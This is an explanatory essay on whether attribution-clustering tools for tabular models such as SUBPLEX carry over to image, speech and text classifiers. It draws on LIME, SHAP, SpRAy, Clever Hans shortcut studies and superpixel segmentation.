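# Can explanation tools built for tabular data extend to image and speech models?

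## What does an explanation tool for tabular data do?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, where each column is a named quantity with the same meaning in every row. In a bank's file of loan applicants, for example, each row is one applicant, and the columns record income, debt, months since the last late payment and so on. Banks and hospitals train machine-learning models on files like this to predict who will default or fall ill. The most accurate models often combine the columns in ways too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have built tools that at least partly explain why a model produced a given output.

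A bad model can still have high test accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID number scores well on test data from the same source but is useless for new patients. A list of the columns behind each prediction would have the ID number near the top, and any doctor would see that something was wrong.

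Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) developed *SUBPLEX*, an interactive tool of this kind, over a year of work with a retail finance company. It is a visual analytics tool, meaning that a person analyzes data using interactive charts linked to computation such as clustering. A data scientist first computes an explanation for each applicant and loads the explanations into SUBPLEX, which sorts them into groups and draws the groups.

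### Explaining a single prediction

A local explanation describes why a model gave its output for one input. It usually consists of attributions, one number per feature (here, per column) showing how much that feature raised or lowered the output. The SUBPLEX studies use two methods to compute attributions, LIME and SHAP.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain a prediction for one patient, it makes thousands of altered copies of the record with some features left out, runs the model on every copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The user also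 limits the number of features in the sum, because a list of hundreds would be too long to understand.

The weighted sum only has to match the model near that one patient, just as a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. A feature can matter a lot for this patient and hardly at all for most others. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the patient, no weighted sum will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the sum fits along with the explanation.

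SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, starts from an older problem. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Take a model that estimates the probability of default from income and debt, and an applicant with a low income and a large debt:

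| What the model has to go on | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Income adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.40 if debt is already known (from 0.40 to 0.80). Income's attribution is the average, 0.30. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after income, so its attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to 0.50, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. The features would account for only 0.30 of that rise if each were added to the starting point alone. The other 0.20 comes from having a low income and a large debt at once, and the averaging splits it evenly between the two features.

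With more features the principle is the same, and the average runs over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of known features, and *f(S)* is the output when only those are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. This fraction is always one half when there are two features. A table with 22 features has about 4.2 million possible sets, so SHAP programs use a sample of these sets or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

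Lundberg and Lee proved that, among all methods that split an output into a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its attribution must not fall. LIME also produces a sum, but with its usual settings it can violate the first or third condition.

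The proof establishes how to divide the output once *f(S)* is given, but it does not define "the output with only income known" for models that cannot run with missing values, which is most of them. Lundberg and Lee fill in the missing values from other cases and average the results. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the features vary independently, but features in credit data depend on one another. In *Heloc credits*, Kurzelewski and Radzikowski used the home-equity loan file that the SUBPLEX studies also use, and could estimate one column, an overall risk score from outside the bank, from the other columns with an average error of 5.5 percent. Filling in values independently therefore produces implausible applicants, such as one with a spotless record and a terrible risk score, and the attributions partly reflect the model's behaviour on them.

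### From single cases to groups

Write the attributions for each applicant as a row and stack the rows. The result is an explanation matrix, a table of attributions with one row per input and one column per feature. It has the same shape as the original file, but every cell now holds a push on the output instead of a salary or a count. Here are four invented applicants, all with the starting value of 0.30 from the example above:

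| Applicant | Income | Debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | +0.27 | +0.22 | 0.79 |
| C | +0.04 | +0.46 | 0.80 |
| D | +0.01 | +0.47 | 0.78 |

The model puts all four at about the same risk. It does so because of both income and debt for A and B, but almost entirely because of debt for C and D. Averaged over everyone, income gets 0.16 and debt 0.34, which describes none of the four. Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022) criticize whole-dataset averages for this reason in *SUBPLEX*, a later version of the same project, noting that a feature may matter a great deal for one group and not at all for the rest. Reading rows one at a time avoids this problem, but nobody can understand the model as a whole by reading thousands of rows. This is why researchers are interested in an intermediate level, the subpopulation, which is a subset of the data studied as a group.

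*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small medical example to show what group-level explanations add. Its model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of their relatives who have it. A feature counts as important for a patient if a small change in it would flip the prediction. Age is the more important feature over all patients, but the results differ between groups. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, while only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives. Neither matters for older patients, because no small change would alter their prediction.

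Clustering attributions to find such groups goes back at least to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). Lundberg, Erion and Lee applied the method to 2,000 people in a census dataset and found subgroups with similar reasons for a high predicted income. They also pointed out that attributions all share the units of the model's output, which makes it easier to define the distances that clustering needs. With the raw data, someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as one late payment.

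*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) tests whether clustering cases by their SHAP values recovers real groups. The test used 1,500 generated cases with ten features and three classes. Cases could reach one of the classes by either of two routes: first feature positive and second negative, or the reverse. A plot of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values formed four clusters, one for each of the two simpler classes and one for each route into the third. This is good evidence that SHAP values can reveal real groups, though the data were designed to have clean routes.

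### How SUBPLEX works

SUBPLEX runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where many data scientists write and run code. The user loads the explanation matrix and chooses how many groups to make. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then assigns each row to the group whose average row is closest to it.

A matrix may have dozens of columns but a screen has only two dimensions, so SUBPLEX then draws a projection, a scatterplot meant to place similar rows near each other. Each dot is an applicant, coloured by group. In the 2020 version, the projection method takes the group labels as an input, strengthens the pull between rows of the same group by 30 percent and shrinks the distances within a group by 30 percent. Chan and colleagues did this to make the clusters easier to see, but it means that the gaps between groups come partly from the drawing method and can make the groups look more distinct than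 they are. The 2022 version switched to UMAP, a widely used projection method.

A panel beside the scatterplot shows the reasons for the model's output, with one line per feature and one bar per group. The length of each bar is the feature's average attribution in that group. The user can sort the lines by one group's bars to see which features contribute most to the model's output for that group. Histograms at the end of each line show the spread behind the averages, and sorting by these brings the features on which the groups differ most to the top.

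All of this depends on shared columns, which are columns of the explanation matrix that mean the same thing in every row. K-means compares two applicants by subtracting one's income attribution from the other's, and a bar shows the average income attribution of several hundred people. If the fourth number in a row stood for income for one applicant and postcode for the next, the program would still run and draw bars, but the bars would be meaningless.

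Meng and colleagues raise a different objection to the bars that applies even to a well-behaved table. SHAP and LIME both test the model on altered or borrowed cases, some of which fall outside the group under study. Two models that give the same output for every member of a group can therefore get different average attributions for it. SUBPLEX uses the attributions it is given, whereas Meng and colleagues' method recomputes them using only members of the group, regroups the cases, and repeats until the result stops improving.

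In the last step, the user can draw a loop around any set of dots, compare its averages with those of the existing groups, and save it as a new group or remove it. The user can also send a selection back to the notebook as an ordinary table for further work. In the 2022 version, the user can also steer the clustering by naming features that should count more, which gives squared differences on those features nine times the weight of differences on any other. SUBPLEX suggests six features, favouring those whose attributions vary little within groups, differ between groups and are large in at least one group.

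The danger of steering is that an algorithm told to separate people by unpaid balance will produce groups that differ in unpaid balance. Yuan and colleagues demonstrate the feature on a wine dataset, where LIME explanations with 52 columns showed no visible groups until the user put the weight on proline, an amino acid. Three groups then appeared, matching the three that SHAP had shown. But they chose proline because it was already known to drive the model, and a user with a new model doesn't have that knowledge.

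### The credit and loan studies

Chan and colleagues tried the tool on home-equity credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. They used 6,600 applicants and 37 features, and trained a neural network to predict whether each application was accepted or rejected. One of the finance experts on the project then reviewed the explanations.

One cluster had no sizeable attribution on any feature. The expert treated its members as noise and removed them. Five groups remained:

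| What stood out in the group | Meaning of the feature |
|---|---|
| Recent inquiries and seriously late accounts | How lately lenders had checked the applicant's record, and how many accounts had gone 60 days or more past due |
| Average age of accounts | How long the applicant had been borrowing |
| External risk estimate | The overall risk score from outside the bank |
| Unknown delinquency | No usable record of late payment in the past year |
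| 30-day delinquency | A late payment of about a month in the past year |

A bank can use most of this. The group that depends on the external risk estimate is less informative because that score already summarizes the applicant's record. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski dropped the column from their own model for that reason. It dominated the other columns, and telling customers that their score was low doesn't show them how to raise it.

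The expert then replaced the most useful features with random numbers and retrained the network to see what it would use instead. For about a third of the applicants, it used a clean payment record. For the other two thirds, no feature had a significant attribution, and the expert concluded that the network was not treating those applicants consistently.

To test meaningless features, the expert added columns of random numbers to the file, retrained the network, and checked how much attribution those columns received. They received very little in the groups with clear reasons but a relatively large amount in the groups without, so the network was relying on noise for applicants who fit no common pattern. The expert had thrown out the same sort of applicants as noise in the first exercise, which in hindsight looks like a mistake. The expert's theory was that such applicants are too few to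 influence the network during training. Nobody tested that, but it led to a sensible plan to generate more training examples like them, and to a warning against relying on the model for unusual cases.

An average over all 6,600 applicants could easily have hidden this, because a small group's long bars shrink to almost nothing when averaged with the short bars of the other applicants.

Chan and colleagues also interviewed five other data scientists, who had between three months and five years of experience building models, for an hour each. The interviewees constantly compared groups. When they saw high attributions on features that the developers had scrambled, they suspected that the model had overfitted, that information had leaked from the answers into the training data, or that the explanation method itself was wrong. The tool prompted the right suspicions but gave them no way to decide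 between these. They were less comfortable with the scatterplot, and several found its positions hard to interpret. The interviews did not measure anyone's performance, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of a quantitative study as a limitation.

The 2022 paper works through a new loan scenario with an imaginary developer called Alice. Her model, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), predicts default with 73.6 percent accuracy. She loads SHAP explanations for 1,975 applicants with 22 features. The first clusters are poorly separated, so she puts extra weight on five features and gets three better-separated groups. The number of months since the last delinquency matters in all three, while average account age matters strongly in one group and unpaid balance in another.

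Alice then looks at the actual values, which the earlier study did not do. In the group where account age matters, the ages run from 0 to 400 months. In the other two groups, they mostly lie between 50 and 120. She suspects that account age has a strong influence only when it is extreme, so she puts applicants below 50 or above 120 months in one group and those in between in another, and compares the attributions. The extremes do have the stronger influence. This is a proper check because the new groups are based on account age itself, not on the clustering. It confirms something about the model, but does not show whether very old or very new accounts actually cause defaults.

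Yuan and colleagues presented this case to eight data scientists at a commercial bank, in remote interviews of about half an hour. The experts liked the tool, and seven of the eight preferred having it inside their coding environment. One described it as a bridge between explanations of the whole model, which are too general, and explanations of single cases, which are too detailed. Some would look at age or race to check for bias, while another cared about the applicants on the border between two groups. One warned that a different projection method might change the conclusions. The interviews are fairly weak evidence in the tool's favor, because one of the eight had helped to design it and the experts were commenting on a finished analysis. It remains unknown whether they would have found a fault in a model sooner with SUBPLEX than without it.

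### The stated limitation

In their 2020 paper, Chan and colleagues say the tool should work for any tabular data a user supplies, whatever the field. They also say that it "only supports numerical data", which limits its use for tasks such as image classification and speech recognition.

The 2022 paper omits this point. Its limitations are that there were only eight experts, all from finance, and that clustering and projection take several seconds. It does not mention images or speech, but it adds a text example in which Yuan and colleagues turn tweets into a table with one column per word.

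A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and a recording is a long list of them. SHAP can give every pixel an attribution, and the attributions form a matrix, as they do for tabular data. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) applied SHAP this way to handwritten digits. The image network was 98 percent accurate, but most of the digits overlapped in a plot of its explanations, because the same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images. Unlike income, pixel 300 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every row. This leaves open what could take the place of a column like income when the data is a photograph, a recording or a paragraph.

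## Images and recordings are already numbers, so why can they not go straight in?

In principle they can. A thousand colour photographs of 200 by 200 pixels make an explanation matrix with 120,000 columns, which k-means would sort into groups and SUBPLEX would draw as bars. The bars would be hard to interpret, however, because a column does not represent the same thing in every photograph. Pixel 500 may be part of an eye in one and sky in the next, so its average attribution describes nothing in particular.

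Recordings have the same problem in time. A typical speech file holds 16,000 samples per second, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Sample 8,000 comes half a second in, when one speaker is in the middle of "yes" and another hasn't started. Trimming a tenth of a second of silence from the start of a file moves every later sample 1,600 columns to the left, although the word sounds the same.

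### An example with six pixels

Suppose a classifier outputs 1.0 for "dog" on three images, each one pixel high and six pixels wide. In two of them it responds to a dog two pixels wide. In the third it responds to a copyright tag, because many dog photographs in its training data came from a website that adds one.

| Image | What the classifier responded to | Attributions of pixels 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
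| A | A dog on the left | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | A dog on the right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | A copyright tag on the left | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The distance between two rows is the square root of their summed squared differences:

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2}=1,\qquad d(A,C)=0$$

With two groups, k-means puts A with C and leaves B alone. A person checking the classifier wants the two dogs together instead, and the tag by itself. A better clustering algorithm would not help, because A and C have identical rows in the matrix, and any algorithm given only the matrix must treat them alike.

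The distance is also a poor measure of how far the dog has moved. If the dog in A moves one pixel to the right, the new row is 0.71 away from the old one. If it moves two pixels, the distance is 1, and it stays at 1 however much farther the dog goes, because the old and new patches no longer overlap.

Averaging does not help either, because the average of A and B is 0.25 on four pixels, which fits neither image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example with photographs of ships. Their network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. In the average over all the ships, the most important region was the centre of the picture.

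A good image classifier makes this worse. Convolutional networks, a standard type, apply the same small filters all over the image, so they can recognize a dog wherever it appears. The attributions move with the dog, so they scatter more widely across the columns when the network is less sensitive to position.

*Less is More* (2024), a paper on finding concise explanations for image classifiers, gives the example of a white wing stripe. Clustering the attribution maps alone would group maps that look alike, but could not group maps of the same stripe at different orientations. The paper proposes comparing pairs of map and image instead. In the six-pixel example, that would at least separate A from C.

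### What a column is worth in a table

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) assembled 45 tabular datasets and required the columns in each to be features of different kinds. This rule excludes images and signals, where every column is the same kind of measurement from a different sensor. For example, pixels 500 and 501 are the same quantity measured in two places, whereas age and weight are different quantities.

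The scrambling they used is rotation. Suppose a file records income and debt in thousands of dollars. Replace the two columns with these mixtures:

$$u=\frac{\text{income}+\text{debt}}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{\text{income}-\text{debt}}{\sqrt2}$$

You can recover the original columns from *u* and *v*, and the distance between every pair of applicants is unchanged. But the rule "income below 30", which used to involve only the income column, now involves both *u* and *v*. A random rotation of a 20-column table mixes all 20 columns in this way.

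On the original tables, models built from decision trees, which test one column at a time, beat neural networks. After a random rotation, the neural networks did better. Only a Resnet, a fairly plain network that makes no use of the original columns, was unaffected by the rotation. Many columns in real tables are also useless. Grinsztajn and colleagues could drop up to half the columns with little effect on the accuracy of the tree models. A learner can ignore a useless column when it is separate, but a rotation mixes a little of it into every column.

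The theory behind this comes from an older paper, Ng (2004), *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. It calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test data in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Ordinary neural networks and most support vector machines qualify. Ng proved that every such algorithm learns some easy problem slowly, one where the right answer depends only on whether a single feature is above a threshold. With *n* features, the number of training examples the algorithm needs to reach an error rate of ε is at least proportional to *n*/ε. A good feature-selection method needs only about log *n* examples.

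Ng also compared two versions of logistic regression on 100 training examples, with one useful feature among as many as 1,000. The version that can set the weights of useless features to exactly zero kept its error very low. The rotationally invariant version quickly approached 50 percent error as useless features were added, which is no better than guessing.

Newer models also work best with a table's original columns. *TabPFN* (2022) describes a network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, and reports that rotating the data hurts it, though less than it hurts tree models. In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed models of this type with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which another neural network represents images internally. With ten labelled images per class, randomly rotating the embeddings raised the average score over 24 tasks from 68.0 to 70.1, on a scale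 where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But rotating eight ordinary numeric tables made predictions worse.

Rotation helped on images because the tabular models rescale every column to the same spread, which inflates columns that are mostly noise, and rotating first evens out the spread. The gain disappeared when Qiao and colleagues used all the labelled images. It is therefore weak evidence that rotation is good for embeddings, but fair evidence that embedding columns, unlike income and age, can be mixed without losing much.

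Rotating the explanation matrix would spoil only SUBPLEX's bars, but a dog that moves from photograph to photograph spoils its groups as well. K-means uses only distances, and a rotation preserves those, so the groups would stay the same. The bars would become unreadable because each would stand for a mixture of 37 credit features. The moving dog rearranges each row differently, which changes the distances and makes the groups wrong too.

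### When position is enough

Pixels can serve as shared columns if the images are already aligned. Medical scans are the clearest case. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warped the heatmaps of brain scans onto a standard brain template before grouping them. A given position then falls in roughly the same part of the brain for every patient, so it makes sense to average over patients. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also presents average heatmaps for groups of brain scans. In one model, the average for one group stood out in the left insular cortex. A neurologist can argue about whether that region should matter because it is a specific part of the brain, unlike "the centre of the picture".

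Handwritten digits are a weaker case. In the standard collection, every digit is centered in its image and about the same size, so the central pixel is blank in most zeros and inked in most ones. Handwriting still varies by a few pixels, which is why the digits overlapped in Lin and Fukuyama's plot.

Position can also serve as a column, as income does in a table, for things that always appear in the same place, such as a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, or a click that one microphone adds at the start of every recording. Clustering by pixels should therefore be good at catching such artefacts in images, but bad at grouping images by how the model interpreted the main object.

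### Words are a halfway case

Text can have one column per word, which is how the 2022 SUBPLEX paper handled tweets. The column for "refund" refers to the same word in every row, wherever it appears in the message, so position is no longer a problem.

Meaning is harder to determine because it depends on the words nearby. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and "good" gets an attribution of +0.3 in "a good film" and −0.3 in "not good at all". The average is zero, so "good" has no visible bar, although the word mattered both times. The histogram that SUBPLEX draws beside each bar would at least show two peaks, one for each use. The attribution of income also varies with context, but income is always the same quantity, whereas a column for "bank" may combine messages about loans with messages about rivers.

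The reverse also happens when two words mean the same thing. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" get separate columns, so two reviews that a model scores low for the same reason can end up as far apart as if the reasons were unrelated. This is a milder version of the problem with the two dogs, because a person reading the bars can see that "cheap" and "inexpensive" belong together, while nobody can see that about pixels 1 and 5.

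### Clustering real heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues put images straight into a procedure much like SUBPLEX's, called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It groups images by their heatmaps, which are attributions drawn as pictures. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a related method for sorting a network's errors and states the assumption that errors with the same root cause should have similar heatmaps. The six-pixel example suggests that this assumption will often be false.

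SpRAy has four steps:

1. **Compute a heatmap for each image.** SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and works back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A unit with a score of 0.6 whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the output.
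2. **Shrink the heatmaps to the same size.** Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells, so each row has 400 columns.
3. **Cluster them.** The program links each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it, and looks for parts of the resulting network that have few links to the rest.
4. **Decide how many clusters are worth a look.** A person then examines these.

The fourth step depends on some algebra. Let *w<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise. For any list of numbers *v*, one per heatmap, define

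$$(Lv)_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)$$

If the heatmaps fall into separate clusters with no links between them, a list *v* can give every heatmap in one cluster the value 1 and all the others 0. Linked heatmaps then always have equal values, so every difference is zero and *Lv* = 0. Each cluster supplies one such list, so the number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of clusters. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero. The program counts the small eigenvalues that come before a sudden jump to larger ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of *L* that works in the same way.

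Researchers tried SpRAy on two classifiers for a benchmark of 9,963 photographs: a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. The two performed about equally well on horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, and the older classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its examiner's reactions.

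SpRAy sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups:

- a horse with a rider
- a copyright tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions
- a copyright tag in a wide picture

Two of the four groups reflect the same thing, the classifier's reliance on the tag. SpRAy presumably separated them because resizing upright and wide pictures to the same square puts the tag in different cells. This is a mild form of the mistake in the six-pixel example, and a person can easily correct it.

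People had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps. SpRAy's new finding was that the deep network used padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges, and the padding around aeroplanes is mostly plain blue. People had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes of object without noticing this.

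Both artefacts have a fixed place, one in a corner and one along the border. Shrinking also helps, because in a picture 480 pixels wide, each of the 20 cells across covers 24 pixels, so small shifts make no difference. The results were much the same with only a 5 by 5 grid, which suggests that the groups depend almost entirely on rough position. The older classifier was also unusually well suited to the method. It divides each image into fixed areas and computes separate features for each, so the evidence it uses is tied to particular places in the image.

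The deep network relied mostly on the horses themselves, and SpRAy found a single dense group of heatmaps for its horse pictures. That result could mean the network had only one way of recognising a horse, or that it had several but the horses stood in so many different places that the heatmaps never formed separate clusters.

### The 2026 re-test

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, partly because the original version still needed a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender (2026) later tested SpRAy more strictly in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compared methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts. Most of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, so the study used SpRAy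 to produce them and checked them against the true labels.

They prepared five datasets, each with two classes and one shortcut, which gives four groups of images. In the face data, for example, the network had to tell whether a person was smiling, and every picture had a watermark in the bottom right corner, faint in some and bold in others. The "symmetric" version had 490 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark and 490 smiling faces with a bold one, but only 10 of each of the other two combinations. The "asymmetric" version had one group of only 10 images and three of 250, 250 and 490. The networks learned the shortcuts. On new faces with all four combinations in equal numbers, the network trained on the symmetric version was right 51.3 percent of the time.

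The last column below gives the share of correct labels in the worst and best of the groups that SpRAy produced.

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut | Correct labels, worst and best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Symmetric: 81.8% and 100%. Asymmetric: 98.4% and 100% |
| Smiling faces | The mouth | Boldness of the watermark | Symmetric: 20.0% and 99.4%. Asymmetric: no usable labels |
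| Blond hair | Hair colour | Gender | No usable labels in either version |
| Tissue slides | Signs of breast cancer | Tint of the images from each hospital | Symmetric: 72.7% and 99.6%, for one class only. Asymmetric: 64.5% and 99.8% |
| Ovarian follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle | One version only: 63.4% and 96.5% |

SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20 percent) belonged there, and it missed four others that did. Anyone using these labels to correct the network would be working mostly with the wrong pictures. One correction method raised the network's average accuracy over the four groups to 68.7 percent with the true labels, but only to 57.0 percent with SpRAy's.

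These labels also had more human help than a real user could count on. K-means and the other automatic algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew scatterplots and marked out the clusters by hand. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results. SUBPLEX also lets users draw loops around dots, but the groups it first shows them come from k-means.

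The Squares result fits the argument about shared columns, because although the small square moves at random, the shortcut is the background, which fills the image. The watermark result is harder to explain, since the watermark sits in the same corner of every face and a method that compares heatmaps by position should have found it easily. A fixed position is therefore not enough for clustering to work. Delzer and Bender, who were also surprised, point out that the horse pictures either had a tag or did not, whereas every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied. They add that ten examples may be too few to form a pattern.

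They compared attributions from layers inside the network, where the columns represent patterns the network has learned to detect as well as positions. This should have made the method less dependent on position, but it still failed on gender, which shows up in many small features of a face at once.

Delzer and Bender mostly blame complicated shortcuts and very uneven groups, but unevenness can't be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric tissue data, 250 healthy slides came from each of the two hospitals, and SpRAy's labels for them were only 71.3 and 64.5 percent correct. Its labels for the cancerous slides, which were split 490 to 10, were 99.8 and 81.8 percent correct.

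SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the intended one. A few slides from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and in the symmetric version these formed a cluster that hid the difference in tint. The pictures of blond and dark-haired people often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Both patterns may be worth knowing about, but a user who didn't already know the answer would have had to open the pictures to tell which pattern a cluster represented.

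## What can serve as a feature of an image?

Explanation tools for images usually use superpixels as features, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. A photograph with tens of thousands of pixels might have 50 superpixels, few enough for LIME and SHAP to handle much like the columns in an applicant's record.

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) examines descriptions of this kind, called interpretable representations. They list the parts of an input that a person can recognise and mark each as present (1) or absent (0). The original photograph is represented by a list of ones, and changing a one to a zero hides the corresponding superpixel, usually under a flat colour.

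Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.86 probability of showing a dog, and the photograph has three superpixels: the dog's head, its body and the grass. There are eight ways to show and hide them, with these invented outputs:

| Head | Body | Grass | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
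| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The output averages 0.69 over the four copies that show the head and 0.09 over the four that hide it, so the head gets an attribution of 0.60. The same subtraction gives the body 0.20 and the grass 0.04.

This is the result of fitting a weighted sum when all eight copies count equally. LIME gives them unequal weights and looks for the attributions *w<sub>i</sub>* that minimise

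$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl[f(z)-b-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr]^2$$

Here *z* is one row of ones and zeros, *f(z)* is the classifier's output for that copy, and *b* is the sum's prediction when everything is hidden. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that hide less. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, fits the same kind of sum. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) gives the weights that make the attributions equal Shapley values. In this example, the Shapley values are also 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04. For real images, both methods test only a sample of the combinations, typically about 1,000 copies for LIME.

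Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a picture of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The network's top prediction was "electric guitar", with a probability of 32 percent. The superpixels with the most weight for that prediction included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

Anyone using this method has to decide how to divide the image into parts and what to replace hidden parts with. Either decision can change the explanation completely.

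### Where to cut

LIME's default segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. SLIC, another common choice, runs k-means, which SUBPLEX uses to group applicants, on the pixels of a single image. Each pixel has three numbers for colour and two for position, and the distance between a pixel and the centre of a patch is

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

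where *d<sub>c</sub>* is the difference in colour, *d<sub>s</sub>* is the distance across the image and *S* is the usual spacing between centres. A large *m* makes position count for more, which produces compact, even patches. Neither algorithm uses any information about what objects look like, so part of a brown dog can end up in the same superpixel as a brown carpet.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared several superpixel algorithms in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, using a network that detects malaria in pictures of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly and marked the sign of infection in each by hand. They ran LIME and measured how well its top-ranked superpixel matched the marked area. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

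| Segmentation algorithm | Average match |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb, which compares neighbouring pixels to find edges | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed, which makes small, even patches | 0.98 |

The default did badly, but the high scores are somewhat inflated because Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise this same score, which a user without hand-marked images could not do. They also warn that the ranking may not hold elsewhere, since small, even patches suit a parasite better than a large, irregular object. Also, the hand-marked areas show where the parasite is, but the network may have used something else. If it relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, a correct explanation would get a low score.

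Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *AttributionLab* by building a network whose workings they knew. Given an image of coloured patches on a plain background, the network names the patch colour that covers the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the network detects each colour and counts its pixels. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. If they had instead trained a network on artificial images, it might have reached the right answers in another way. One network that they trained on a different artificial dataset reached 100 percent accuracy without using the objects in the centre of the image.

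Each explanation received an F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on pixels that matter and most of those pixels receive some. With a pass threshold of 0.5, LIME failed using the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm and passed using Quickshift, though it would have failed with Quickshift at 0.6. It passed at both thresholds using SAM (the Segment Anything Model), a large neural network trained to outline objects. The classifier and images were the same each time, so the difference came from the segmentation. The images were flat patches on a plain background, which are easy to outline, so SAM's advantage might be smaller on cluttered photographs.

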